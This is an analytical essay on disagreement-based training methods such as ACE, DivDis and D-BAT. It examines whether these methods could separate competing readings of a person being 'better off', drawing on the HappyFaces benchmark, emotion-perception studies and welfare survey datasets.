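Suppose the target data are 1,000 unlabelled vignettes, each a short description of a life, and the lower bound is 0.1. ACE then looks for 100 vignettes on which the two heads disagree. An even split gives two groups of 50. In group (1,0), head 1 predicts "better off" and head 2 predicts "not better off". In group (0,1), the predictions are reversed.

The program starts by calculating the probability that each vignette $x$ belongs to each group:

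$$q_{10}(x)=p_1(1\mid x)\,p_2(0\mid x),\qquad q_{01}(x)=p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x).$$

Here $p_1(1\mid x)$ is the probability of "better off" according to head 1, and so on. Early in training, the values for four vignettes might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Life | Head 1: "better off" | Head 2: "better off" | $q_{10}$ | $q_{01}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good life | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
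| Ordinary bad life | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Contented but deceived | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Gloomy but accomplished | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Next, the program ranks all 1,000 vignettes by $q_{10}$ and puts the top 50 in group (1,0), then ranks them by $q_{01}$ and puts the top 50 in group (0,1). The deceived person would probably land in group (1,0) and the gloomy achiever in group (0,1). The program then treats each group's labels as the correct answers. For the deceived person, it trains head 1 towards "better off" and head 2 towards "not better off", even though head 2 had leaned slightly towards "better off".

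In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for their proofs, the loss over $N$ target examples is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACE}}=-\frac1N\sum_{x}\big[m_{10}(x)\ln q_{10}(x)+m_{01}(x)\ln q_{01}(x)\big],$$

where $m_{10}(x)$ is 1 if the program has selected $x$ for group (1,0) and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $m_{01}(x)$. The program multiplies this loss by a weight, adds the ordinary loss on the labelled source examples and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the total. Then it repeats the whole procedure, so a vignette selected at one step may drop out at the next. Real training uses small batches. With the 64 target examples per batch that Daniels and colleagues used for photographs, a bound of 0.1 selects about three for each group.

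ACE and D-BAT treat the ordinary good life in the table differently. Both heads assign nearly all their probability to the same answer, so D-BAT's penalty on that life would be 3.24, compared with 0.73 on the deceived one. D-BAT would therefore push most strongly for disagreement on a case where all the readings give the same answer. ACE doesn't select that case, so it adds no penalty there.

Training a model on its own guesses is an old technique called self-training, which is known to reinforce early mistakes. If the first 50 vignettes in a group share a writer's favourite phrase, the heads may learn to disagree about the phrase. Daniels and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the assumed mix rate at 0 and raising it in equal steps after each pass through the data. With a final bound of 0.1 and five passes, each group might grow from 0 vignettes to 12, 25, 37 and then 50. In their tests,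 this schedule greatly improved ACE 0.5 when the true mix rate was low but helped ACE 0.1 only modestly.

Daniels and colleagues expect the design to place class boundaries where there is little data, let the heads train together stably, and give the correct pair of readings the lowest possible loss whenever the lower bound holds.

A vignette close to a head's decision boundary has a predicted probability near 0.5. If ACE selects it, training pushes that probability towards 0 or 1, which moves the boundary away from the vignette and others like it. The boundary should settle where there are few examples to push it further. This helps if examples of the same kind form clusters with gaps between them, a common assumption in self-training.

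Daniels and colleagues built that assumption into their simplest test. They adapted a toy problem in which Lee and colleagues had spread points evenly over a square, and instead gathered the points into a tight cluster at the centre of each quarter. The test therefore can't show how well ACE works without gaps between clusters. Photographs of birds on land and on water may well form clusters, but satisfaction with life comes in degrees and plenty of people are moderately satisfied, so there might be no empty region between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" where a boundary could fall.

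### What the lower bound guarantees

The claim about the lowest loss has a proof. A loss is a *proper scoring rule*, in this setting, if no pair of heads can score better than the pair that reproduces the two readings exactly. Suppose 50 vignettes truly belong to each group and ACE is set to select 50 for each. The correct heads give probability 1 to each of these disagreements, so ACE selects the right vignettes and the loss is $-\ln 1=0$, the lowest value possible. If ACE is set to select 60 for a group instead, it must include ten vignettes on which the readings don't disagree in that way, and each of the ten adds to the correct heads' loss. The loss is therefore proper exactly when the number to be selected for each group doesn't exceed the number that truly belong to it.

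Daniels and colleagues prove that D-BAT's penalty is proper only at a mix rate of 1. DivDis's is proper only if the two readings are statistically independent on the target data, which requires a mix rate of

$$r^*=\Pr(C_1=0)\Pr(C_2=1)+\Pr(C_1=1)\Pr(C_2=0).$$

When both readings label half the examples 1, $r^*$ is 0.5, which matches the result Benoit and colleagues proved for their square. It changes when the labels are uneven. In the celebrity photographs, with hair colour and gender as the two concepts, Daniels and colleagues calculate an $r^*$ of 0.59 when the true mix rate is 0.5, and 0.75 when the true rate is 0.75. DivDis's preferred rate depends on how common each label is, which someone without target labels may not know.

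ACE needs only a lower bound, which is a much weaker requirement. But it guarantees only that the loss doesn't penalize the correct pair, not that training will find it. Daniels and colleagues point out that even ERM is trivially proper in this sense. ERM's loss has no term for the target data, so the correct pair ties for the lowest loss with every other pair that fits the source.

To count the pairs that tie under ACE, we assume the 1,000 vignettes have the same make-up as the earlier set of 100, with 800 ordinary lives and 50 of each odd kind. The table lists the number of disagreements between each pair of readings and shows whether they meet each of two possible requirements: 50 vignettes in each group, or 100 disagreements of either kind.

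| Readings | First alone says "better off" | Second alone says "better off" | 50 in each group? | 100 in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and satisfaction | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasure and desire | 100 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasure and objective goods | 150 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction and desire | 50 | 0 | No | No |
| Satisfaction and objective goods | 100 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Desire and objective goods | 50 | 0 | No | No |

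With 50 in each group, three pairs of readings reach a loss of zero, and the loss doesn't favour any of them over the others. Many unrecognisable pairs also reach zero. The four odd lives allow 16 answer patterns, which form 120 pairs. In 55 of these pairs, each head classifies at least one kind of life as better off that the other does not, which is all that ACE requires. Only three of the 55 are pairs of columns from the original table of readings. As with DivDis, which pair the network learns must then depend on which features it learns easily.

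The pairs without pleasure don't meet the requirement of 50 in each group because their disagreements all go in one direction. For example, no one in the table has their desires satisfied without also being satisfied. A user who knew this could tell ACE to look for disagreement in that direction only. Daniels and colleagues did this in an experiment with language models, and they present this kind of adjustment as an advantage over earlier methods. To use it here, though, the user would have to know a good deal about the readings before training.

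### Results on six datasets

The main comparison covers six datasets in which two concepts match completely in the source data. Three are artificial: the toy square, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to cars and trucks. The other three are Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and a two-class version of the MultiNLI sentence pairs. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate of each target set over five values (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and trained ACE 0.1, ACE 0.5, DivDis, D-BAT and ERM three times in each condition.

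They scored both heads of a pair, one against each concept, instead of only the better head. But they used labelled test data to decide which head went with which concept, so the scores show how well the pair covered the two concepts after this matching. A user with only unlabelled vignettes couldn't match the heads this way.

ACE did better than the earlier methods when its lower bound on the mix rate was correct and fairly close to the true rate. The performance of DivDis and D-BAT varied with the mix rate broadly in line with the proofs. Across the three realistic datasets, ACE 0.5 did about as well as or better than every other method on the worst group.

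The guarantee doesn't require the bound to be close to the true rate, but performance can depend on it. A bound of 0.1 is valid at all five mix rates, yet ACE 0.1 lost accuracy as the mix rate rose, probably because of simplicity bias. If the readings disagree on every target example but ACE requires disagreement on only a tenth of them, the heads can revert to the easier feature on much of the remainder. A very low bound therefore keeps the loss proper but may produce poor results.

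How disagreements are divided between the two groups also had a large effect. At a mix rate of 0.5, one group of disputed celebrity photographs makes up 49% of the target data and the other only 1%. Splitting a 0.1 bound evenly would require 5% in each, which is impossible for the smaller group. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a version of the loss that combines both kinds of disagreement into one total on the three realistic datasets, and a version with separate totals on the artificial ones. When they swapped the two versions, performance fell on both sorts of data. Someone starting from unlabelled lives would have to guess whether the groups were balanced, which Daniels and colleagues already knew for their datasets.

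A separate experiment used standard Waterbirds, where a few source photographs don't follow the usual pairing of bird and background. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread across runs.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
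| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The most impressive figure is the 90.7% for backgrounds. Both heads were trained on bird labels, yet one learned to recognise backgrounds almost as well as the other recognised birds. DivDis's second head reached only 72.9%. This difference matters more than any gain on birds for someone who wants to inspect two rival readings and choose between them.

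ACE 0.5's 3.2-point lead over DivDis on the worst group is much less convincing, because DivDis's scores varied by more than that between runs. Daniels and colleagues call the lead substantial in one passage and the two scores comparable in another, and "comparable" seems right. ACE 0.1 was well behind DivDis and barely ahead of ERM. ACE 0.5's bound exactly matched the mix rate of the Waterbirds target data, which is 0.5.

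These figures also bear on the claim that ACE trains stably. ACE trains both heads together, unlike D-BAT, and the results of ACE 0.5 varied much less between runs than those of DivDis or D-BAT. But ACE 0.1 uses the same procedure, and its worst-group accuracy varied more than DivDis's. At least part of the stability therefore seems to come from choosing the bound well.

D-BAT's average of 60.2% warrants some caution because it is far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported. One possible reason is the weight on the disagreement term. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15 for Waterbirds, although they note that Pagliardini's team had found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They also split the training budget between D-BAT's two models, so each got half the passes through the data and half the batch size.

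In a variation on the experiment, one head learned from bird labels and the other from background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%, probably because its first model, which the second is trained to disagree with, now tracked the background more cleanly. ACE 0.5 reached 94.8% on backgrounds and 75.6% on the worst group. The extra labels would not help under complete correlation, because the two sets of source labels would be identical.

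### Estimating the mix rate from validation loss

To choose the bound without target labels, Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE repeatedly with different bounds and comparing the validation loss on held-out source and target examples. They average the loss within each group, so selecting more examples doesn't automatically raise it. The loss should stay low while the bound is below the true mix rate, because ACE can find enough examples on which the readings disagree. It should rise once the bound exceeds that rate, because ACE then has to select examples on which the readings agree.

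In the vignettes, many of these extra examples would be ordinary lives. The heads can't easily disagree on them without also misclassifying similar lives in the source data, so some of the loss remains no matter how long training continues.

Daniels and colleagues tried this on their four image datasets. They varied the total bound and the share required of the smaller group, then smoothed the results into a map of validation loss. The map gave a very strong signal of the true mix rate on the two artificial datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs.

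To choose a bound from the map, Daniels and colleagues took the highest one whose loss fell within the lowest 20%. They call this threshold ad hoc because they picked it after seeing the true mix rates and the test results. They also describe it in two slightly different ways, once as a percentile and once as a share of the range. It is unknown whether 20% would suit other data or networks, and the procedure needs many training runs. They suggest that future methods might estimate the mix rate from the network's uncertainty or by detecting unfamiliar inputs, though a detector would have to ignore examples that look new but on which the readings still agree.

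Four readings raise another difficulty, because each pair has its own mix rate. Choosing the highest bound with a low loss favours whichever pair disagrees most. Among the recognised pairs in the set of 1,000 vignettes, that would be pleasure and objective goods, so satisfaction and desire would be lost. The desire head would do even better when paired with a head that reverses its answers on every odd life, a pair that DivDis's loss also favoured. These two heads also disagree on 200 vignettes, but split them evenly, 100 in each group. The loss may not rise at the true rate if the heads disagree about an unrelated feature, a limitation that Daniels and colleagues acknowledge.

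Validation loss was more reliable for choosing among versions of ACE trained with the same bound. On five datasets, the combined source and target loss tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. Source loss alone was misleading, because versions that fitted held-out source examples better tended to make more errors on the target. Daniels and colleagues could therefore tune ACE without target labels, which earlier researchers had often used to tune methods that were supposed to work without them. The combined loss worked less well for the rival methods, and so badly for D-BAT that Daniels and colleagues chose among its models by their performance on the source data instead.

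### Commercial interests and outside checks

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, founded Aligned AI, which helped fund the work, as did a grant from the US National Institute on Aging. The company had promoted ACE long before it published the details. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, described a test in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin is always at the far right of a level, so training doesn't show whether the goal is to get the coin or to go right. When the coin was moved elsewhere, an agent trained with ACE that had seen 50 examples of the coin in new places collected it 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the best previous software. The 2025 paper tests only classifiers, so it doesn't verify the game result.

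According to Kahn, Aligned AI had raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million, and Gorman said a patent on ACE was pending. The 2025 paper also calls the method patent pending. A page on the patent tracker Prosecution Insights, *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*, lists a US application that Aligned AI filed in April 2023. By May 2026 the examiner had issued a first, non-final rejection for obviousness, to which an applicant can reply. It isn't clear whether that application covers ACE.

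Outsiders had little to examine before the ACE paper came out. When Leask, Armstrong and Gorman posted an earlier demonstration of Aligned AI's technology, a reader asked how it worked and was told that the details would appear in a forthcoming paper. As of October 2026, the ACE paper still appears to be in its first version, and no independent group seems to have published a replication. The experiments by Benoit and colleagues support ACE's premise about the mix rate, but they predate the ACE paper and don't test its solution.

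## A test on faces: separating a smile from the word "HAPPY"

In 2022, three years before the ACE paper, Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a public benchmark based on Armstrong's toy example of smiles and printed words. The announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, describes the task. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". The unlabelled images also include faces whose expression conflicts with the word.

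| Image | Label by expression | Label by caption | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | 1 | 1 | Labelled and unlabelled data |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | 0 | 0 | Labelled and unlabelled data |
| Smiling, "SAD" | 1 | 0 | Unlabelled data only |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | 0 | 1 | Unlabelled data only |

A method must return two classifiers, one that sorts the images by expression and one that sorts them by caption, without information about which unlabelled images belong to which row. Aligned AI asks for both because someone building an emotion detector would want to classify by expression, while someone extracting text from images would want to classify by caption. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling a single image whose expression and caption conflict. Aligned AI considers this a better use of the person's time than asking about strange images one by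 one, because that one label also determines how to classify the others.

### Why 0.75 is the floor

The validation images contain the four combinations in equal numbers, so the expression and the word conflict in half of them. Aligned AI warns that an algorithm can score 0.75 by "mostly random behaviour" and that only results above this level matter.

If both heads follow the caption, they get every image right on the caption task and half of them right on the expression task, so their average score is $(1.0+0.5)/2=0.75$. Any two heads that fit the labelled data and agree with each other get the same average. On a conflicting image, the two tasks have opposite correct answers, so a shared answer is right for one task and wrong for the other.

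More generally, suppose both heads classify all the ordinary images correctly. Let $a$ be the share of conflicting images on which the first head follows the expression and the second follows the caption, and $b$ the share on which they do the reverse. Then

$$\text{average score}=0.75+0.25\,(a-b).$$

The table applies this to four pairs of heads.

| Pair of heads | Expression task | Caption task | Average |
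|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the caption | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Both guess at random on conflicting images | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One answers "happy" if there is a smile or the word "HAPPY", the other only if there are both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One follows the expression, the other the caption | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The heads in the third row disagree on every conflicting image and still score no better than two identical heads. So disagreement raises the score only when it separates the smile from the word. DivDis and the version of ACE with separate totals both discourage this pair of heads, because all its disagreements go in one direction.

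### The published scores

Aligned AI set two targets for other researchers to beat. One is the lowest mix rate in the unlabelled data at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The other is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Methods that need few conflicting images do better on both, and the company eventually wants a method that can detect the ambiguity from a single one.

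Aligned AI tested two versions of its own method, "extrapolate", which it had not yet published. One version was tuned for low mix rates. The best results it reported were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. The announcement doesn't give separate accuracies for the two classifiers. If 0.925 is their average and they made no mistakes on ordinary images, they were right about 85% of the time on the conflicting ones. That is a good result for unlabelled data in which 90% of the images are ordinary. The 0.903 is also better than it may look, because it includes a mix rate of 0%, where there are no conflicting images to learn from and a method can be expected to score only about 0.75.

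The comparison with DivDis is less informative. The announcement shows DivDis's results only in a chart, without giving scores in the text. DivDis's preferred mix rate is around 50%, but the benchmark's average only counts rates up to 30%. That range suits a method designed for low mix rates, and Aligned AI designed both the benchmark and the method. The ACE paper doesn't settle the comparison, because HappyFaces isn't among the six datasets Daniels and colleagues used, and it is unclear how closely "extrapolate" resembled the published ACE.

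A contest modelled on HappyFaces provides two figures for DivDis at the rate that suits it best. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) describes the contest, which used old and young faces captioned "old" or "young". Entrants received 20,000 labelled images, in which the caption always matched the face, and about 70,000 unlabelled ones, in which it matched half the time. EffiSciences scored only the classifier meant to judge the face's age, so one that followed the caption would get 50%.

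DivDis reached 64% after training on a subset of the images. It reached 97% on an easier practice set that used hair colour in place of age. The smaller training set may explain part of the gap, but EffiSciences also describes hair colour as much simpler to classify than age. DivDis recovered age poorly even though age, like hair colour, is visible in a photograph and the test used the mix rate that suits the method. The heads can therefore miss a reading that is present in the input because it is too difficult to find.

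### Three objections from readers

One commenter on the HappyFaces announcement thought the task looked more like clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups, than generalising to new situations. A simple solution would sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify the two ordinary ones. One classifier would then count the third cluster as happy and the fourth as sad, and the other would do the opposite. The commenter didn't expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels. A better program would use the labelled images as clues to the shape of two of the clusters, which is called semi-supervised clustering.

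This seems a fair description of the task, and ACE relies on a similar assumption when it looks for gaps between groups of examples. But finding the four clusters doesn't settle how to label them. A classifier could also count both conflicting clusters as happy, or both as sad, and still match every labelled image. The commenter's recipe leaves out these two options because the benchmark's rules already reveal that the wanted readings give opposite answers on conflicting images.

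The same commenter suggested that a failure of simple clustering might mean two classifiers aren't enough to prepare for every way a concept could split. HappyFaces can't test this, since it fixes the number of readings at two. Aligned AI replied that it had intended the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring, in which a program helps engineers notice and correct a concept that splits into different readings after deployment. The commenter accepted this framing. Whether two classifiers are enough matters more in monitoring, though, because the engineers won't know how many readings to expect.

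Another reader, who wanted to organise a contest, asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images and training one classifier on the face and another on the word. The answer was to treat this as cheating, because the entrants would be using their own knowledge of what the features were. The first commenter agreed that it would be cheating in a benchmark but added that a customer buying a safety product would want the engineers to build in such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the field.

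This kind of knowledge is hard to separate clearly from ordinary engineering. EffiSciences allowed entrants to use networks pretrained on ImageNet but not to label images by hand. A reader of *New hackathon*, EffiSciences' announcement of the contest, asked whether it would count as hand-labelling to pick out the parts of a pretrained network that respond to faces but not to text, and train a classifier on those.

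Cropping works on HappyFaces, an unusually easy case, because the two readings occupy separate parts of the image and a person can point to each. Readings can't be separated this way in a written description of someone's life, where a single sentence about a promotion may bear on pleasure, satisfaction and desire at once.

### Expressed, perceived and felt happiness

A perfect score on HappyFaces would show that a method can separate a facial movement from a printed word, neither of which is the feeling people usually mean by "happy". Expressed emotion is what a person's face, voice and body do. Perceived emotion is what an observer takes the person to feel, and felt emotion is what the person experiences. Aligned AI calls the smile detector an emotion classifier, which is reasonable only to the extent that smiles accompany feelings.

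Smiles track happiness only loosely. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of infants, children, people blind from birth and adults in many cultures. It found that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that happy people don't smile consistently enough, and smiles aren't confined closely enough to happy people, for a smile to diagnose happiness. The same facial movements can accompany different emotions, and they often communicate something other than an emotion.

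Suppose, for illustration, that 60 out of 100 happy people smile in their photographs, and so do 30 out of 100 people who aren't happy. Of the 90 people who smile, 60 are happy, or about 67%. A perfect smile detector used to predict happiness would be right about the 60 people who are happy and smiling and the 70 who are neither, which is 65% of the 200 people.

Happiness is probably one of the easier emotions to see. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) describes a study of photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only happiness, fear and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. An actor's job is to make emotions visible, so these results may overstate how much an ordinary face reveals.

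A face may still show more than whether someone is smiling. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) describes an analysis of 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, then used a neural network to measure the accompanying face and head movements. Video of this kind might support a better guess about felt happiness than a photograph does, but HappyFaces covers only whether a face is smiling.

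### Whose judgement the labels record

A person who labels a photograph "happy" usually knows only what the photograph shows about its subject, so the label records perceived emotion and depends on who is looking. *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective* reports detailed ratings of 1,000 photographs and finds that observers could differ considerably over some expressions. Its model is designed to represent both this ambiguity and the intensity of each expression, so that a weak smile and a disputed one need not receive the same score.

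Culture and context also affect which emotions people see in a face. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies of the Hadza of northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. The researchers think people interpret faces using knowledge they learn from their culture. In the study of actors, volunteers rated the photographs both alone and with the scenarios, and the emotions they inferred changed with the context.

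Expert labellers don't remove the difficulty. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark with 40 categories of emotion, uses psychology experts' ratings of computer-generated faces. These faces belong to nobody, so there are no real feelings to check the ratings against. A classifier that matches the ratings perfectly has learned how these experts perceive faces, which may be useful but isn't evidence that it can detect what anyone feels.

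Disagreement training could, in principle, separate some readings of perceived happiness. For example, two groups of observers might agree on broad smiles but differ over faint ones. Each group's average judgement would depend only on the photograph, so two heads could learn the two averages. The heads couldn't learn judgements that observers base partly on a scenario unless the input included that scenario.

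### When the evidence is missing from the input

Two separate obstacles could keep a head from learning felt happiness in a test like HappyFaces. The first is the labelled data. In the invented example, 40 happy people don't smile and 30 unhappy people do, so a head that classified everyone's feelings correctly would contradict 70 of the 200 smile-based labels. The ordinary loss on the labelled images would therefore push it towards detecting smiles instead. Researchers could avoid this by using only labelled photographs of people whose expressions matched how they said they felt, so that every label fit both readings.

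That selection would do nothing about the other obstacle, which lies in the images themselves. A head is a function of its input, so it must give identical inputs the same answer. If a happy person and an unhappy one produce photographs that look the same, every head misclassifies one of them. Let $F$ be 1 if the person feels happy and 0 otherwise. The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on felt happiness from an image $x$ is

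$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\{\Pr(F=1\mid x),\ \Pr(F=0\mid x)\}\big].$$

The best possible classifier gives each image the more probable answer and is wrong whenever the less probable one is true. If the smile is the only clue in the invented example, accuracy can't exceed 65%. Clearer photographs or further clues in the face could raise that limit. Changing the training loss wouldn't help, because DivDis, D-BAT and ACE compare only the answers that heads compute from the image. More heads or more unlabelled photographs of the same kind wouldn't help either.

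Forced disagreement may even give a misleading impression of success here. A second head trained to disagree with a smile detector has to use another visible feature, such as the lighting or the person's age. A user who expected the second head to detect felt happiness might then wrongly conclude that it does.

The same limit applies to written descriptions of lives. Suppose a vignette describes the deceived man's cheerful days and affectionate friends but leaves out what those friends really think of him. The same text would fit a man whose friends are loyal. On the desire reading, only the man with loyal friends is better off, but no head can label the two men differently when their descriptions are the same.

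## What data would separate the readings of "better off"

To try disagreement training on welfare, a team would need source data in which the label "better off" fits every reading it hopes to recover. It would also need target data about lives on which those readings differ, described in enough detail to show the difference. The bird, digit and face labels used to test DivDis, D-BAT and ACE don't record how well anyone's life is going. A few large datasets come closer, but their makers designed them with pleasure in mind.

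### What the existing welfare datasets record

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about morality. Its utilitarianism part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Paid workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, a person learns that they have cancer, on their birthday in one scenario and on their wedding day in the other. Workers ranked the birthday scenario as more pleasant. Hendrycks and colleagues chose pleasantness because they follow Bentham in thinking that pleasure and pain especially strongly influence well-being.

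*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with silent video clips averaging about 14 seconds. For its Video to Valence dataset (V2V), workers compared pairs drawn from 26,670 clips and chose the more pleasant one. For a larger companion dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), about 13 people per clip reported which of 27 emotions they felt. One of the 27 is "satisfaction", but the instructions define it as the good feeling of having something you wanted happen. A deceived man can have that feeling too, so it measures neither life satisfaction nor the fulfilment of desires.

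Even "pleasant" has more than one reading in V2V. The instructions told workers to pick the clip that other workers would find more pleasant, and suggested that they imagine being in the scene. Some clips came from online forums for failed stunts and painful accidents, and people may enjoy watching a man slip on ice even though they would hate to be him.

These datasets can still serve as source data, because a classifier never sees the instructions. The rankings fit all four readings if the more pleasant scenario in every pair is also the one people would want, be more satisfied with and gain more from. The cancer pair probably meets this condition. A pair that set a pleasant evening of drinking against a dull evening of revision might not, and the team would then have to remove it, because its label would push every head towards pleasure. Removing all such pairs leaves the four readings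 completely correlated in the source data. Pagliardini and colleagues showed that several earlier methods that use unlabelled data can't improve on ordinary training in that situation.

Subtle comparisons in the source data can also rule out unwanted readings. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the V2V rankings with 51% accuracy, close to chance, when they used only the amount of joy that viewers reported. Using all 27 emotions raised this to 89.6%. A head that responded only to joy would therefore contradict almost half the labels. It would have done much better on a dataset that only compared delightful clips with terrifying ones.

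Both teams discarded cases on which people disagreed. Hendrycks and colleagues had seven more workers check each utilitarianism ranking and kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair of clips only if at least eight of nine workers gave the same answer. This filtering suits source data, where the readings are supposed to agree, but it removes many of the cases that would be most useful as target data. ETHICS includes about 1,000 disputed stories on which readers of a Reddit forum had split almost evenly, but those readers were judging whether someone had acted wrongly, not whether anyone was better off.

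The discarded pairs wouldn't make an ideal target set either. The workers were answering a question about pleasantness, so many of their disputes were probably about taste, such as whether a large spider is fascinating or disgusting. To find disputes about "better off", a team should ask workers which person is better off and leave the phrase undefined.

*EALM* (2023) describes QA-ETHICS, which merges the parts of ETHICS and rewrites them as questions and answers, with test sets equivalent to the originals. The new format doesn't change what the labels mean, so the utilitarianism examples still record judgements of pleasantness.

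All these datasets describe moments instead of lives, which is their most serious shortcoming. A 14-second clip can't show whether someone's friends are loyal or how that person would judge the past ten years. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that each text contains all the information needed to judge it. That is reasonable for a text about someone biting into a sour apple, but judging a whole life requires far more information.

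### Using rankings instead of yes-or-no labels

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE expect a class label for each input, while these datasets rank one input against another. The gap is easy to bridge. Both teams train a network to give each scenario or clip $x$ a score $U(x)$, then convert the difference between two scores into the probability that the first is more pleasant:

$$p(x\succ x')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x)-U(x'))}}.$$

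With several heads, each would have its own score, and the disagreement loss would compare their probabilities on unlabelled pairs. Ranking suits welfare well because satisfaction comes in degrees, and nobody has to decide how satisfied a person must be to count as "better off".

The pairs in the target set would need to be chosen carefully, however. In the running table, everyone who is better off on the objective-goods reading is also better off on the desire reading, so the two readings never rank two of these lives in opposite orders, although lives that differ on the objective-goods reading are sometimes equal on the desire reading. A better pair might be a man who wanted very little and got all of it, and a distinguished scientist who achieved only half of what she had hoped for. The man is better off on the desire reading, and the scientist is better off on the objective-goods reading.

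### Survey answers that already come apart

Some of the readings differ in ordinary lives, not just in thought experiments. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. Respondents reported their feelings on the previous day, such as enjoyment, worry and stress. They also rated their current life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. The questions about feelings are close to the pleasure reading, and the ladder question is close to the satisfaction reading.

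The two kinds of answer were only weakly related, with all correlations below 0.31, and they were associated with different circumstances. Each number in the table shows how strongly a circumstance was associated with the answers relative to high income, which is set to 1. A negative number means people in that circumstance did worse.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Rating of life |
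|---|---|---|
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Religion important in daily life | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| No time with friends or family yesterday | −7.13 | −0.75 |

A degree was associated with a better rating of life but had almost no association with positive feelings. Compared with high income, a day alone had about seven times as strong an association with feelings but a weaker one with the rating of life. Kahneman and Deaton caution that headaches and solitude may look more important for feelings than they are, because the survey asked about all three for the same day.

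In a well-known result on income, people's ratings of their lives kept rising with income well beyond $120,000 a year, while their feelings stopped improving at about $75,000. If this result held without qualification, wealthy people would be an easy source of cases where pleasure and satisfaction differ.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such plateau. He prompted people on their phones to report how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average feelings rose linearly with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

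The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found the plateau only among the least happy 15–20% of people, whose feelings improve with income up to about $100,000 and very little after that. Among the happiest 30%, feelings improve faster above that income. The researchers attributed the 2010 study's overstated plateau to its yes-or-no questions, on which people with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. The scale could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones, so it measured unhappiness rather than happiness.

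Two labels taken from survey answers can differ simply because one is a cruder measurement. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries over time, used graded questions about feelings and found that feelings also improve with national income. It suggests that poor measures may partly explain why earlier researchers found weaker links between the two. *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being* points out that the questions also cover different periods, since surveys usually ask about feelings over a fixed period but about life satisfaction without one.

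Income is therefore a poor way to separate pleasure from satisfaction. It is also only weakly related to feelings, with a correlation of 0.09 between average happiness and log income in the phone data. The weak correlation between feelings and ratings of life is more useful. If two yes-or-no labels each divide a population in half and have a correlation of 0.31, they disagree on $(1-0.31)/2$, or about 35%, of people. Measurement error would account for some of this disagreement, because one bad day is weak evidence about a person's usual mood. Even so, data from ordinary people could well contain enough disagreement to separate these two readings.

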